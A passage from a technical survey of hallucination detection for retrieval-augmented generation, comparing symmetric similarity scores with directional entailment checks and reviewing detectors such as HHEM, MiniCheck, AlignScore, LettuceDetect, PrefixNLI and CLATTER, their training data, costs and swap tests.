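Other symmetric scores also fail to distinguish the two answers. Both answers have an F1 of 0.67. They also have the same cosine similarity, 0.71, when each text is represented as a list of ones and zeros marking which facts it contains.

A symmetric score can also rank answers in the wrong order. An answer that states only fact a has a Jaccard similarity of 1/4, while an answer that states all four facts plus one invented fact has a similarity of 4/5. Any threshold that accepts the faithful answer also accepts the answer with the invented fact.

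Long sources make this worse. If a source states 100 facts and an answer repeats three of them, the similarity is 3/100 = 0.030. Adding one invented fact lowers the similarity only to 3/101 = 0.0297, although it lowers the supported share from 1 to 0.75. Adding a fourth fact from the source instead would raise the similarity to 0.040, so the score mostly measures how much of the source the answer repeats. Comparing the answer with only the closest passage or sentence in the source reduces the penalty for omission, but the warranty example shows that the ambiguity remains even between single sentences.

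A one-way measure can be just as simple. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, compute the fraction of the answer's words that do not occur in the source, ignoring common words such as "the":

uncovered fraction = 1 − |answer words ∩ source words| / |answer words|.

The fraction's denominator counts only the answer, so omissions carry no penalty. On 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, the fraction reached an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.560 for an off-the-shelf NLI model and 0.655 for Vectara's HHEM, both of which took over 200 times as long.

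However, the comparison favors word counting. The NLI model received only three sentences of the source, and HHEM received a source cut off at 512 tokens. Pooling the tasks also improved word counting's result. About 64% of the answers that turned structured data into text contained hallucinations, against 18% of the answers to questions, so a score does better on the pooled data if it tends to be higher for data-to-text answers. Within a single task, the uncovered fraction reached only 0.68 to 0.70.

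Counting words also ignores how they combine. If the source reads "Ann sold the company to Ruth" and the answer is "Ruth sold the company to Ann", the uncovered fraction is zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch contradictions that reuse the source's words. On three of the six source datasets in another benchmark, HaluBench, the uncovered fraction performed close to chance, scoring 0.49 to 0.54.

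### How embeddings treat a changed fact

Besides facts, the similarity between two embeddings depends on topic, wording and style. Adeola measured how much more these affect similarity than a single fact does. For each of 83,263 short texts, a language model wrote both a long paraphrase, meant to keep every fact, and a near-copy with one alteration. In one near-copy, calculations about a magnesium surface became calculations about a beryllium surface.

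On the 8,327 test texts, an ordinary embedding model gave the altered copies an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, and the faithful paraphrases 0.83. It scored the altered copy higher than the paraphrase in 99.6% of cases. The test is deliberately hard because the paraphrases average five times the length of the originals. Still, RAG answers often copy a sentence from the source with one detail wrong, and a similarity threshold low enough to accept faithful paraphrases will also accept those altered sentences.

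Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, traces this to how developers train embedding models. Training gives texts similar vectors if they share vocabulary, names and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their vectors are similar.

Marín asked someone without expertise to answer 212 questions from memory and paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The average cosine similarity between paired answers ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 across embedding models. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, where chance is 50%. In subjects whose answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, the rate was only 57%. These tests show how embeddings represent errors, but they don't measure support directly because they compared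 answers with questions and used no source.

### Training for equality of facts

Adeola also tried to correct the embeddings by training a model, FOF-80M, on the same kind of triplets to place the original closer to the faithful paraphrase than to the altered copy. It succeeded in 29% of test cases, up from 0.4%. But the training rewards factual parity, which is the wrong test for support.

Adeola tested the effect on entailment with SNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. A simple classifier received the embeddings of a premise and a hypothesis and labelled the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its accuracy was 71% with the original embeddings and 53% with FOF-80M's. The proof about symmetric scores does not apply to this classifier, because it received the two embeddings in order. The drop means that the embeddings themselves carried less usable information about entailment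 after training.

The second test used SummEval, which contains expert ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. One rating, consistency, measures whether the article supports the summary. The correlation between this rating and the cosine similarity of article and summary was weak, at 0.206, and training reduced it to 0.020.

Two examples suggest why similarity scores can misjudge consistency. Experts gave full marks for consistency to a summary about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto. The original model gave it a similarity of 0.91, but FOF-80M gave it 0.45, apparently because the summary left out details from the article. Adeola calls this the omission penalty. The opposite error occurred with a summary of a Liverpool article, which combined the right names with invented claims about drug use. Its similarity rose from 0.41 with the original model to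 0.89 with FOF-80M.

The omission penalty probably does not explain the whole decline. The correlation with fluency ratings also fell, from 0.119 to 0.013, and a summary can leave things out and still be fluent. Part of the cause may be that FOF-80M gives most pairs of texts high scores within a narrow range. On SNLI, training raised the average cosine from 0.52 to 0.89 for entailment and from 0.30 to 0.80 for contradiction. The study also covers only one small model, and nobody checked the generated training texts by hand. It is good evidence that getting better at detecting changed facts does not by itself make a model better at detecting support, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline comes from direction.

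### "The Semantic Illusion"

The most direct test of similarity scores on RAG hallucinations is by Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*. It combines three scores, each of which is higher for more suspicious answers:

- One minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest retrieved document.
- An NLI score, 1 − minⱼ maxₐ P(document d entails sentence j). For each sentence of the answer, it takes the document that entails it most strongly, and the least supported sentence then determines the score.
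- The fraction of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

The main detector averages the three. Sinha set its threshold by scoring a calibration set of known hallucinations and choosing the value that about 95% of them exceeded. This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that the detector will catch about 95% of new hallucinations of the same kind. It does not limit false alarms, and a detector that flags every answer would also meet the target.

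As a sanity check, Sinha paired documents with answers to other questions on similar topics. The detector caught 96% of these mismatches with no false alarms. But on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct answers and false ones that ChatGPT wrote, it flagged every correct answer. On RAGTruth, its false alarm rate was 88%. That figure comes from only 65 faithful answers, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is 77%.

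Sinha also tested the scores separately on HaluEval, along with several other methods:

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 94.5% | 100% |
| NLI score | 94.2% | 100% |
| Word-level score | 95.1% | 98% |
| Ensemble of two NLI models | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

Sinha concludes that all the scores fail because they measure semantic similarity. That explanation does not fit the NLI score, which takes the document as premise and the answer's sentence as hypothesis, as a support check should. The word-level score also compares the texts in only one direction. Symmetry therefore cannot fully explain the failure, and putting the texts in the right order is not enough to make a detector work.

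The pattern of errors suggests another cause. Flagging 94.5% of answers at random would give a false alarm rate of about 94.5%, so a rate of 100% is worse than guessing. When Sinha lowered the recall target to 80%, the combined detector still flagged 90% of the correct answers and missed 19% of the hallucinations, so about two-thirds of the answers it passed were hallucinations.

Length may explain this. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including in HaluEval. Many correct answers in HaluEval's question-answering part are only a name or a short phrase. Such an answer omits nearly everything in the document, which lowers its cosine similarity, while a false answer in a full sentence can repeat much more of the document. A bare name also gives an NLI model no complete claim to judge. Sinha did not test this explanation, and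 controlling for length would be a useful check.

HaluEval is also a poor guide to how well detectors work on live answers. Sinha describes its hallucinations as real, but ChatGPT wrote them on instruction. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a trained detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on hallucinations that models had produced without being told to. Instructed hallucinations seem to have features that make them easier to detect.

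Other results also suggest that HaluEval's hallucinations can be distinguished from correct answers. In Marín's experiments, cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, though this baseline compared the answer with the question, not the document.

The NLI ensemble in Sinha's table imitates the system Goswami and Kurra (2025) describe in *HALT-RAG*. The original had 98.4% precision and 97.4% recall on HaluEval's questions, which implies a false alarm rate of about 2%, compared with 57% for the imitation. But the original used a classifier trained on HaluEval itself, with inputs that included text lengths and word overlap. The classifier may have learned what false answers in HaluEval look like as well as whether the source supports them.

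The RAGTruth result is more relevant to RAG because models produced those hallucinations during ordinary tasks. But Sinha reports only the combined detector on RAGTruth, so the result doesn't show how cosine similarity and NLI perform separately. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested NLI separately on RAGTruth sentences. NLI did worse than a score that needs no trained detector and measures how much a sentence's probability under a language model drops when the source is removed. That score reached an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the language model. A specialised fact-checking model given the whole source did better than this score, as did a language model used as a judge.

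The 95% recall target also makes the similarity scores look worse than a looser target would. The threshold must be low enough to catch the least suspicious hallucinations, so a few odd cases can make the detector flag nearly everything. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the document and the answer and replied "faithful" or "hallucination", did not have to meet this target. Its false alarm rate was 7%, but its recall was 67%, so it missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still have a false alarm rate of about 78% at that recall, so GPT-4o-mini does have an advantage. But its one-word verdicts have no threshold to lower, so the experiment does not show what its false alarm rate would be at 95% recall.

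Sinha suggests reducing computation by screening all the answers with embeddings and having a language model verify only those flagged. On HaluEval at the 95% target, the screen flags every correct answer, so the language model would still verify almost all the answers, and the few it skipped would all be hallucinations.

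## How detectors are trained to judge support

A similarity score compares two vectors, each computed from one text alone. A cross-encoder takes the source and the claim as a single input and returns one judgement about the pair. This lets it treat the two texts differently, but whether it learns to judge if the source entails the claim, rather than the reverse, depends on its training examples.

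### Reading both texts at once

A cross-encoder joins the two texts into one sequence, with a special marker between them. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, then processes the sequence in layers, and in each layer the representation of a token (a word or part of a word) draws on other tokens in both texts. The network can therefore compare "30 days" in a claim with "14 days" in its source before it produces a score. Embedding the two texts separately may blur that difference.

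The network distinguishes the two texts by their position. Vectara warns users of HHEM-1.0, its first open detector, that the source must come first and the text being checked second. Other detectors put the words "premise" and "hypothesis" in front of the texts.

A detector assigns a score f(a, b) to a source a and a claim b. With cosine similarity, f(a, b) always equals f(b, a). A cross-encoder can score the two orders differently because swapping the texts changes its input sequence, but it can still learn a symmetric f. If word overlap predicts the training labels well, the network can learn to measure overlap and ignore which text is the source. It learns to distinguish the source from the claim only if the training data include pairs whose correct label depends on the order.

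Reading the texts together also takes more computation. An embedding model processes each text once, while a cross-encoder processes every combination of source and claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) point out in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs of the model.

### From three labels to two

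NLI data usually have three labels, but most hallucination detectors return only two. To train MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues relabel both neutral and contradiction as "unsupported", and they note that contradictions are rare in their test data. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) justify using two labels on the practical ground that users typically want to know whether to trust an output.

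Merging neutral and contradiction into a single "unsupported" label can change a verdict. Suppose a three-label model gives a claim a probability of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. Entailment is the most probable label, but the claim is more likely to be unsupported (0.60) than supported (0.40). Developers using a three-label model should therefore compare the entailment probability with a threshold instead of taking the top label.

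A two-label detector's output doesn't show the operator how to repair an answer. If the source contradicts "30 days", the system can take the correction from the source, but if the source doesn't mention bank transfers, the system has to search again or delete the claim.

Merging the neutral and contradiction labels can also hide a weakness in the training data. If nearly all the unsupported examples are contradictions, a model can do well by learning to detect contradiction, which is a symmetric relation. It will then accept invented details that don't contradict the source. The merged label counts don't show this imbalance, so developers should count the neutral pairs before merging.

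A detector can be trained to use all three labels. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned to label claims in answers to scientific questions as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. The model had the highest weighted F1 on the public leaderboard of a shared competition, and fine-tuning worked better than prompting large language models.

### HHEM from version 1.0 to 2.1-Open

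Vectara released the first version of the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) in November 2023. It is a cross-encoder based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model that represents text instead of generating it. Vectara trained it first on NLI data and then on the FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS data sets.

The labels merge when the published training code takes a DeBERTa model already trained for NLI and replaces its final layer with a new one that has a single output. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from NLI. Each new training example has a source, a summary and a label of 0 or 1, and the trained model returns a score between 0 and 1.

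A detector can learn direction in the NLI stage because NLI data contain many one-way entailments. FEVER and VitaminC are also suitable, since they pair claims with evidence that may or may not support them. PAWS differs because its labels mark whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is a symmetric relation.

HHEM-1.0 can read at most 512 tokens, counting both texts, which is too short for many RAG systems. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reports that examples in RAGTruth average 801 tokens, with a maximum of 2,632. If the software cuts off the end of a source, it may remove the sentence that supports a claim, and the detector will raise a false alarm.

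Vectara removed the length limit in its next version, which it offers only as a hosted service. Vectara's *HHEM v2* also describes calibration, which adjusts scores so they can be read as probabilities. Among answers with a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80% should be consistent with their sources. Vectara calibrated the scores on the test part of the AggreFact benchmark and on RAGTruth summaries. Although it had not trained the model on RAGTruth, accuracy at a fixed threshold on either dataset is not a fully independent test, because calibration changes which answers fall below the threshold.

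HHEM-2.1-Open, from 2024, made the longer input available in the open model. It uses T5, a Google model that takes and produces text, with the tokenizer of FLAN-T5, the version Google trained to follow written instructions. Vectara wraps each pair in a prompt that begins "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" and labels the two texts "Premise" and "Hypothesis". The model has two outputs, one for hallucinated and one for consistent.

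The labels make the role of each text explicit, but a caller can still put the texts in the wrong places. The labels also do not define support. The prompt uses the word "true", but the detector is meant to reject a true claim that the source does not support, so it has to learn that distinction from its training examples. Vectara doesn't list those examples in the model card, so users cannot tell whether PAWS is still among them. The card does show that the model can respond to direction, since it gives a score of 0.65 for "California" as evidence of "United States" and 0.13 for the reverse.

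### What paraphrases can teach about direction

Paraphrase detectors trained on existing data tended to label any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases, including "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". To correct this, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases.

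The PAWS researchers made many of the pairs by swapping words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the results natural. They made others by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserves the meaning. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. BERT, an earlier model in the same family as DeBERTa, correctly judged only 33% of the PAWS pairs from the website Quora after training on Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised this to 85%.

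A hallucination detector needs this skill to tell "Ann sold the company to Ruth" from "Ruth sold the company to Ann". But the skill does not involve the direction of entailment. Neither sentence supports the other, so the right label is "unsupported" whichever one is the source.

Paraphrase is a symmetric relation, and Zhang and colleagues removed any remaining clue by randomly changing which sentence of a word-swapped pair came first. The effect on training follows from the usual loss function. Suppose two sentences a and b have the label "paraphrase" and appear in either order equally often. The expected loss is

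−½ [log f(a, b) + log f(b, a)],

which is lowest when both scores are 1. For a non-paraphrase, it is lowest when both are 0. The best possible model of these data is therefore symmetric.

Some paraphrase labels may train a detector to make mistakes. "Ann bought two red lamps" and "Ann bought two lamps" are not paraphrases, yet the first sentence supports the second. A detector that learns to treat "not a paraphrase" as "unsupported" would flag the second sentence, even though leaving out "red" is harmless. Such pairs are probably rare in PAWS because word swapping keeps all the words, though back-translation allows small differences.

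PAWS can therefore be useful alongside data that do teach direction, but it can't replace them. Vectara has not published the proportions in HHEM-1.0's training mix or a version trained without PAWS, so it is unclear whether PAWS weakened what the model had learned from NLI.

### How MiniCheck builds its examples

Tang and colleagues took a more direct approach by creating examples in which a small change to the source removes support for a claim. They started with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and processed each one in five steps:

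1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, which are its smallest separate statements.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not individually.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes a new document from the same sentences with one left out. It also checks whether the affected fact still follows from the other sentence in its pair and the claim's other facts. If it does, the researchers discard the document.
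5. GPT-3.5 merges each possible combination of facts into a shorter claim. For each document, a claim is unsupported if it includes the fact that lost a sentence, and supported otherwise.

A claim with n facts gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, including the full claim. There is one complete document and up to 2n documents with a missing sentence, so the method can produce (2ⁿ − 1)(2n + 1) labelled pairs, or 15 for two facts and 49 for three. The actual number is lower because GPT-4's check in step 4 rejected 53% of the documents.

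One of the published examples starts from the claim that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at a stadium in Tijuana that holds 3,000 people. It has two facts, the number of people and the capacity. The complete document does not mention a capacity of 3,000. It reports that the stadium used to hold 1,500 and that a renovation doubled this, so the model has to combine the two sentences. The labels are as follows:

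| Document | "Over 5,000 people are staying there" | "The stadium holds 3,000" | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| Without the doubling | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Without the old capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Without the caravan's size | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

The full claim appears with both labels and the topic stays the same, so a model can't predict the label from the topic or from how plausible the claim sounds. Removing a sentence from the document usually leaves too little information to support the claim, rather than contradicting it. Removing the unsupported fact from the claim changes the label back to "supported". The examples teach the containment rule, that a claim may omit information from its source but not add any.

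A symmetric score cannot fit these labels. If we count only the full claim's two facts, the complete document shares one fact with the short claim about the number of people, and the document without the doubling shares one fact with the full claim. The overlap is the same in both pairs, but only the short claim is supported. A model that fits both labels has to account for which text contains the extra fact.

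However, the training data pair a long source with a short claim, as a RAG detector's input normally does, and include no examples in which the two are swapped. A detector trained on these data learns the direction of entailment in that form, but it may still misjudge two short sentences, or the negations and quantifiers that reverse the usual relation between specific and general terms.

GPT-4-written documents may differ from real ones, so Tang and colleagues built a second set from about 300 news articles. They divided each article into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence, which served as a claim. They then removed sentences from the parts one at a time and used GPT-4 to check which facts in the claim still had support. They also tested each claim against the other two parts, which may repeat its information in different words.

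The two methods produced about 7,000 examples each. The researchers trained the main MiniCheck model, a version of FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters, on these 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI data set of examples that existing models got wrong. They put the examples from news articles last, which they believe helped the model readjust to real documents.

Three of the researchers labelled 40 pairs from each synthetic set and settled their differences by discussion. The automatic labels matched theirs only 80% of the time for the Wikipedia claims and 78% for the news articles. Many disagreements involved the "most likely" standard of entailment. For example, one claim is that a couple married in a Scottish village, but the document only shows that they lived there after the wedding.

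When Tang and colleagues trained the model on the ANLI examples alone, without the synthetic data, its average balanced accuracy across ten data sets fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. How the synthetic examples were made also mattered. In a simpler method, GPT-4 inserted errors into correct summary sentences. A model trained on 7,000 of the resulting examples did worse than chance on documents with a missing sentence. One likely reason is that inserted errors often conflict with the source, so the model is trained on fewer claims that merely lack support.

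### AlignScore's mixture of tasks

AlignScore, published in 2023, was trained on 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore's developers created these pairs from data for seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Each pair is labeled as aligned or not aligned, with one of the three NLI labels, or with a number between 0 and 1.

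To score a long answer, AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It computes

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(chunk i supports sentence j),

where n is the number of sentences. Each sentence therefore gets the score of its best chunk, and the answer gets the average. Averaging can hide a hallucination. If nine sentences score 1 and an invented one scores 0, the answer scores 0.9. Taking the lowest sentence score would expose the problem. The formula also assumes that a single chunk contains all the evidence for a sentence, so it can reject a sentence that combines facts from two chunks.

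The training mixture treats direction inconsistently. NLI, fact verification and summarization data distinguish a source from a claim, while paraphrase and semantic similarity data treat both texts alike. The conflict is clearer in Wang and colleagues' own model, LIM-RA, which uses three labels for all tasks. They label pairs with a similarity of at least 0.45 "faithful", so a fairly similar pair counts as support in either order. They also label most non-paraphrases in PAWS as contradictions, although sentences about two flights in opposite directions, for example, do not contradict each other.

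Despite this, LIM-RA outperformed AlignScore with about a tenth as much training data, averaging 83.1% AUROC over four benchmarks against AlignScore's 79.6%. LIM-RA's developers had removed several kinds of noise from AlignScore's training data. For instance, AlignScore's developers had used a language model to generate wrong answers to questions, but many of these were the same as the right answer or close to it.

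LIM-RA's training also included altered names and numbers, which AlignScore had handled poorly. AlignScore gave 0.97 to a sentence in which "Marie Louise" had become "Mari Louze", but its score fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft". These errors are unrelated to direction, so a detector can make them even when it has the right inputs in the right order.

### Labelling each token

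LettuceDetect marks the unsupported words in an answer instead of scoring a whole sentence. Kovács and Recski based it on ModernBERT, an encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens, though they limited the input to 4,096. The model reads the retrieved passages, the question and the answer as one sequence, and estimates the probability that each answer token is hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a highlighted span.

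LettuceDetect is a detector trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinated words. In one example, a passage explains that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the rest, but the answer has "highest 75%". The annotators marked only that phrase. Unlike many earlier detectors of this type, LettuceDetect was not trained on natural language inference (NLI).

The labels partly determine the direction of the check because they apply only to the answer. During training, the source and the question affect the predictions, but only the answer's tokens contribute to the loss. An omitted fact has no token in the answer, so the model has nothing to flag. This suits a support check, but it works less well when an omission makes a claim stronger. If the source reads "Unopened goods are returnable" and the answer reads "Goods are returnable", the answer is unsupported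 even though every word of it appears in the source, and no single word is clearly at fault.

Labels for individual words are expensive to collect, so newer work often generates them. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes versions of LettuceDetect for seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic. A language model rewrites correct answers to contain hallucinations and marks the altered tokens. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) uses a similar approach to train a detector with 4 billion parameters, starting from 4,500 Wikipedia documents. With both methods, as with HaluEval, a detector may do well on hallucinations written on instruction but worse on natural ones.

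### Judging unfinished sentences

The detectors above judge only complete claims. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) judges an answer while the language model is still writing it, which requires a new definition of entailment. An unfinished text counts as entailed if the source entails at least one sensible completion of it.

Suppose the source allows returns of unopened goods within 14 days. The source does not support "The shop accepts all returns" as a full sentence, but those words are still acceptable as the beginning of one, because the generating model may continue with "that arrive unopened within 14 days". An ordinary NLI model might reject them too early.

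The researchers derived the labels from answers in which hallucinated spans were marked. A prefix, the text of an answer up to a given point, counts as entailed if it stops before the first hallucinated span and as not entailed if it includes the whole span. They excluded prefixes that stop inside the span. Their model, MiniTruePrefixes, is a small Llama model that they trained first on complete summaries and ANLI, and then on prefixes. On unfinished text from RAGTruth, its F1 for detecting hallucinations was 47.6%, compared with 33.3% for MiniCheck. Detection remains difficult early in a sentence. In the first third, the model's F1 was only 27%, up from 4.9% before the second stage of training.

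The judgements can steer the writing. For each likely next token, MiniTruePrefixes estimates p, the probability that the source entails the text so far with that token added. If p is below 0.5, the system changes the token's logit ℓ, the raw score from which the writing model computes probabilities, to

ℓ + λ log(p / (1 − p)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.2, the added term is −1.39, which reduces the token's weight to a quarter of what it was. On one set of news summaries, this raised the share of supported sentences from 81.5% to 87.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

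That measurement came from MiniCheck, so the gain could partly reflect errors that the two detectors share. However, Harary and colleagues also found an improvement when GPT-4.1 rated the summaries. The method needs access to the writing model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Prompted models and CLATTER

A general-purpose language model can check support without special training. The simplest prompt contains a document, a claim, and an instruction to answer yes if the document supports everything in the claim and no otherwise. This wording sets the direction of entailment, from document to claim, but does not specify how carefully to compare the texts.

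CLATTER, short for Claim Localization & ATTribution for Entailment Reasoning, spells out the comparison. Eliav and colleagues instruct the model to work through these steps in one response:

1. Split the claim into sentences, and split the sentences into sub-claims that the document could confirm or refute.
2. Search the document for evidence about each sub-claim. Quote the phrase that supports or contradicts it, or mark the sub-claim as neutral if there is no such phrase.
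3. Check combinations of sub-claims in the same way.
4. Accept the claim only if the document entails every sub-claim. A single neutral or contradicted sub-claim makes the whole claim unsupported.

Suppose the source is "Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days" and the claim is "Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days, and the shop pays the postage". The model can quote the source for the return period but not for the postage. The postage sub-claim is therefore neutral, so the whole claim fails.

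Combinations matter because statements that are each correct can be wrong when combined. In an example from the paper, a source describes two women named Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal. The claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two statements that each seem supported. The third step should catch the error, but in the cases Eliav and colleagues examined by hand, the models never found a contradiction this way.

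When a claim is split, the original must entail each sub-claim, or the model will test something the answer did not assert. Together, the sub-claims must cover the whole claim, or the check may miss an invented detail. Conditions often cause trouble. For example, "The shop refunds goods that are unopened and under 14 days old" does not split into "The shop refunds unopened goods" and "The shop refunds goods under 14 days old", because both are stronger than the original and a correct answer could fail.

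The researchers tested CLATTER on 500 claims from each of three data sets, half of which were supported. It raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points over the simple prompt for four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best of these, o4-mini, reached 80% to 87%. Four non-reasoning models gained an average of 1.9 points, but all four did worse on summaries of interviews, some slightly and some considerably.

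A smaller test used 100 claims per data set to assess the parts of the method separately. The figures below are averages over the eight models and three data sets.

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 73.3% |
| Also use three labels | 75.0% |
| Also quote evidence | 76.4% |

The differences are small for a test of this size, but they suggest that splitting a claim helps little by itself. Tang and colleagues also found little benefit from splitting facts in a separate step, which changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered the main MiniCheck model's by 1.4. Using three labels seems to help even though the final verdict uses only two, perhaps because the model has to look for a reason to choose between "contradicted" and "neutral".

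Quoting evidence had a clearer effect on the reasoning itself. In a manual review of 40 claims, DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 97% of sub-claims with CLATTER and 72% without it. An operator can also use a simple text search to confirm that each quotation occurs in the source, though not that it supports the sub-claim.

The paper's comparison with MiniCheck is less convincing. Eliav and colleagues report 55.6% accuracy for MiniCheck on the question-answering data. Tang and colleagues had reported balanced accuracy of 84% to 85% on the same data for all three versions of their model. Random variation in a sample of 500 can't explain a gap this large, so the two teams probably ran the model differently.

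### What the methods cost

The published figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they are more useful for rough comparison than for exact ranking. The dollar amounts are 2024 prices for checking the same 13,000 claims.

| Detector | What it needs | Size and running cost |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | A source and a claim | Under 600 MB of memory; about 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor |
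| MiniCheck | 35,000 training examples, 14,000 of them synthetic | 770 million parameters; $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million training examples; five days of training on eight GPUs | 355 million parameters; $0.20 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | Answers with hallucinated words marked | 396 million parameters; 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU |
| MiniTruePrefixes | Labels for unfinished text; access to logits | 1 billion parameters; writing takes 1.4 to 2.9 times as long |
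| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | No training | $107 |
| CLATTER | No training; preferably a reasoning model | Many more output tokens than a simple prompt |

A trained detector takes little compute to run, but its accuracy may not carry over to new material. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared how well detectors located hallucinated words in 6,461 texts from six tasks. On questions with retrieved passages, LettuceDetect, a trained detector, had an F1 of 0.83, and a prompted GPT-5-mini had 0.60. On biographies, LettuceDetect fell to 0.20, while GPT-5-mini had 0.53.

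The questions came from RAGTruth, the collection on which LettuceDetect was trained, so LettuceDetect's advantage on them is unsurprising. The biographies are an imperfect test of support because their original labels depend on Wikipedia, and Huang and Lane later used GPT-5 to retrieve a source for each biography. If a fact is correct but missing from the retrieved text, a detector that rightly flags it as unsupported is marked wrong.

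The prompted model was nevertheless the most consistent across tasks, so it is a reasonable starting point for an operator without labelled examples. An operator with a few thousand labelled answers from the system's own traffic may get better accuracy at a much lower running cost by fine-tuning a small model, as Galimzianova and colleagues found for scientific questions. The labelled answers should include claims that add a plausible detail to the source without contradicting it, because a detector can learn to recognise contradictions without learning that the source must entail the claim, rather than the reverse.

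## Testing whether a detector respects direction

The simplest test of direction is to run a detector on two sentences, then swap them and run it again. Vectara publishes the scores from such a test of HHEM-2.1-Open, with one sentence about California and one about the United States. The pair scores 0.647 when the California sentence is the source and 0.129 when the sentences are swapped. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the supported claim and flags the invented detail.

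This result rules out a symmetric score, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector detects entailment. If the scores differed between the two orders at random, the correct order would still score higher half the time. "United States" is also a more common phrase than "California", so a detector that simply gave higher scores to claims with common wording would produce the same pattern. The threshold also matters, because HHEM-2.1-Open would flag both claims at 0.7.

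Another pair on the same model card has the source "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the claim "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg", and it gets a suitably low score of 0.054. Like the word-swapped pairs in PAWS, this pair tests whether the detector distinguishes who did what. It doesn't test direction, because the right verdict is the same whichever sentence is the source.

### The swap test

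In their 2018 swap test, Wang and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis of every test pair in an NLI data set, left the labels unchanged and measured accuracy again. Since most entailments hold in only one direction, "entailment" is usually the wrong label after the swap, so a good model's accuracy on those pairs should drop sharply. Its accuracy on contradictions should stay about the same.

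| Model | Entailment pairs, original | Entailment pairs, swapped | Contradictions, original | Contradictions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.856 | 0.080 | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| InferSent | 0.880 | 0.087 | 0.859 | 0.682 |
| DGA | 0.854 | 0.422 | 0.711 | 0.650 |
| ESIM | 0.884 | 0.324 | 0.861 | 0.701 |
| KIM | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.845 | 0.796 |
| ADV | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.646 |

InferSent's fall from 0.880 to 0.087 is therefore a good sign. ADV, which was trained with extra examples generated from logical rules, stayed at 0.86, so it still called most of the reversed pairs entailments, as a model would if it treated entailment as a kind of similarity. Some of those pairs are paraphrases that entail each other, but probably far fewer than 86%. Wang and colleagues said the result needed further investigation.

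However, a collapse doesn't prove that a model understands direction. CBOW averages a text's word vectors, which discards word order, and it fell as low as InferSent. The way people write NLI data may explain this. Crowd workers writing an entailed hypothesis often replace a specific word with a generic one, such as "dog" with "animal", so a model can learn to associate generic words in the hypothesis with entailment. The swap moves those words into the premise, and the model stops predicting entailment without having compared the texts. The results for contradictions support this explanation, because three of the models lost 16 to 18 points on them even though a contradiction holds in either order.

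Testing a hallucination detector by swapping the two texts requires new labels, because an unsupported pair can become supported in the reverse order. A safer procedure starts with pairs that people have judged in both orders, keeps those where entailment holds in only one direction, and scores the detector against the correct label for each order.

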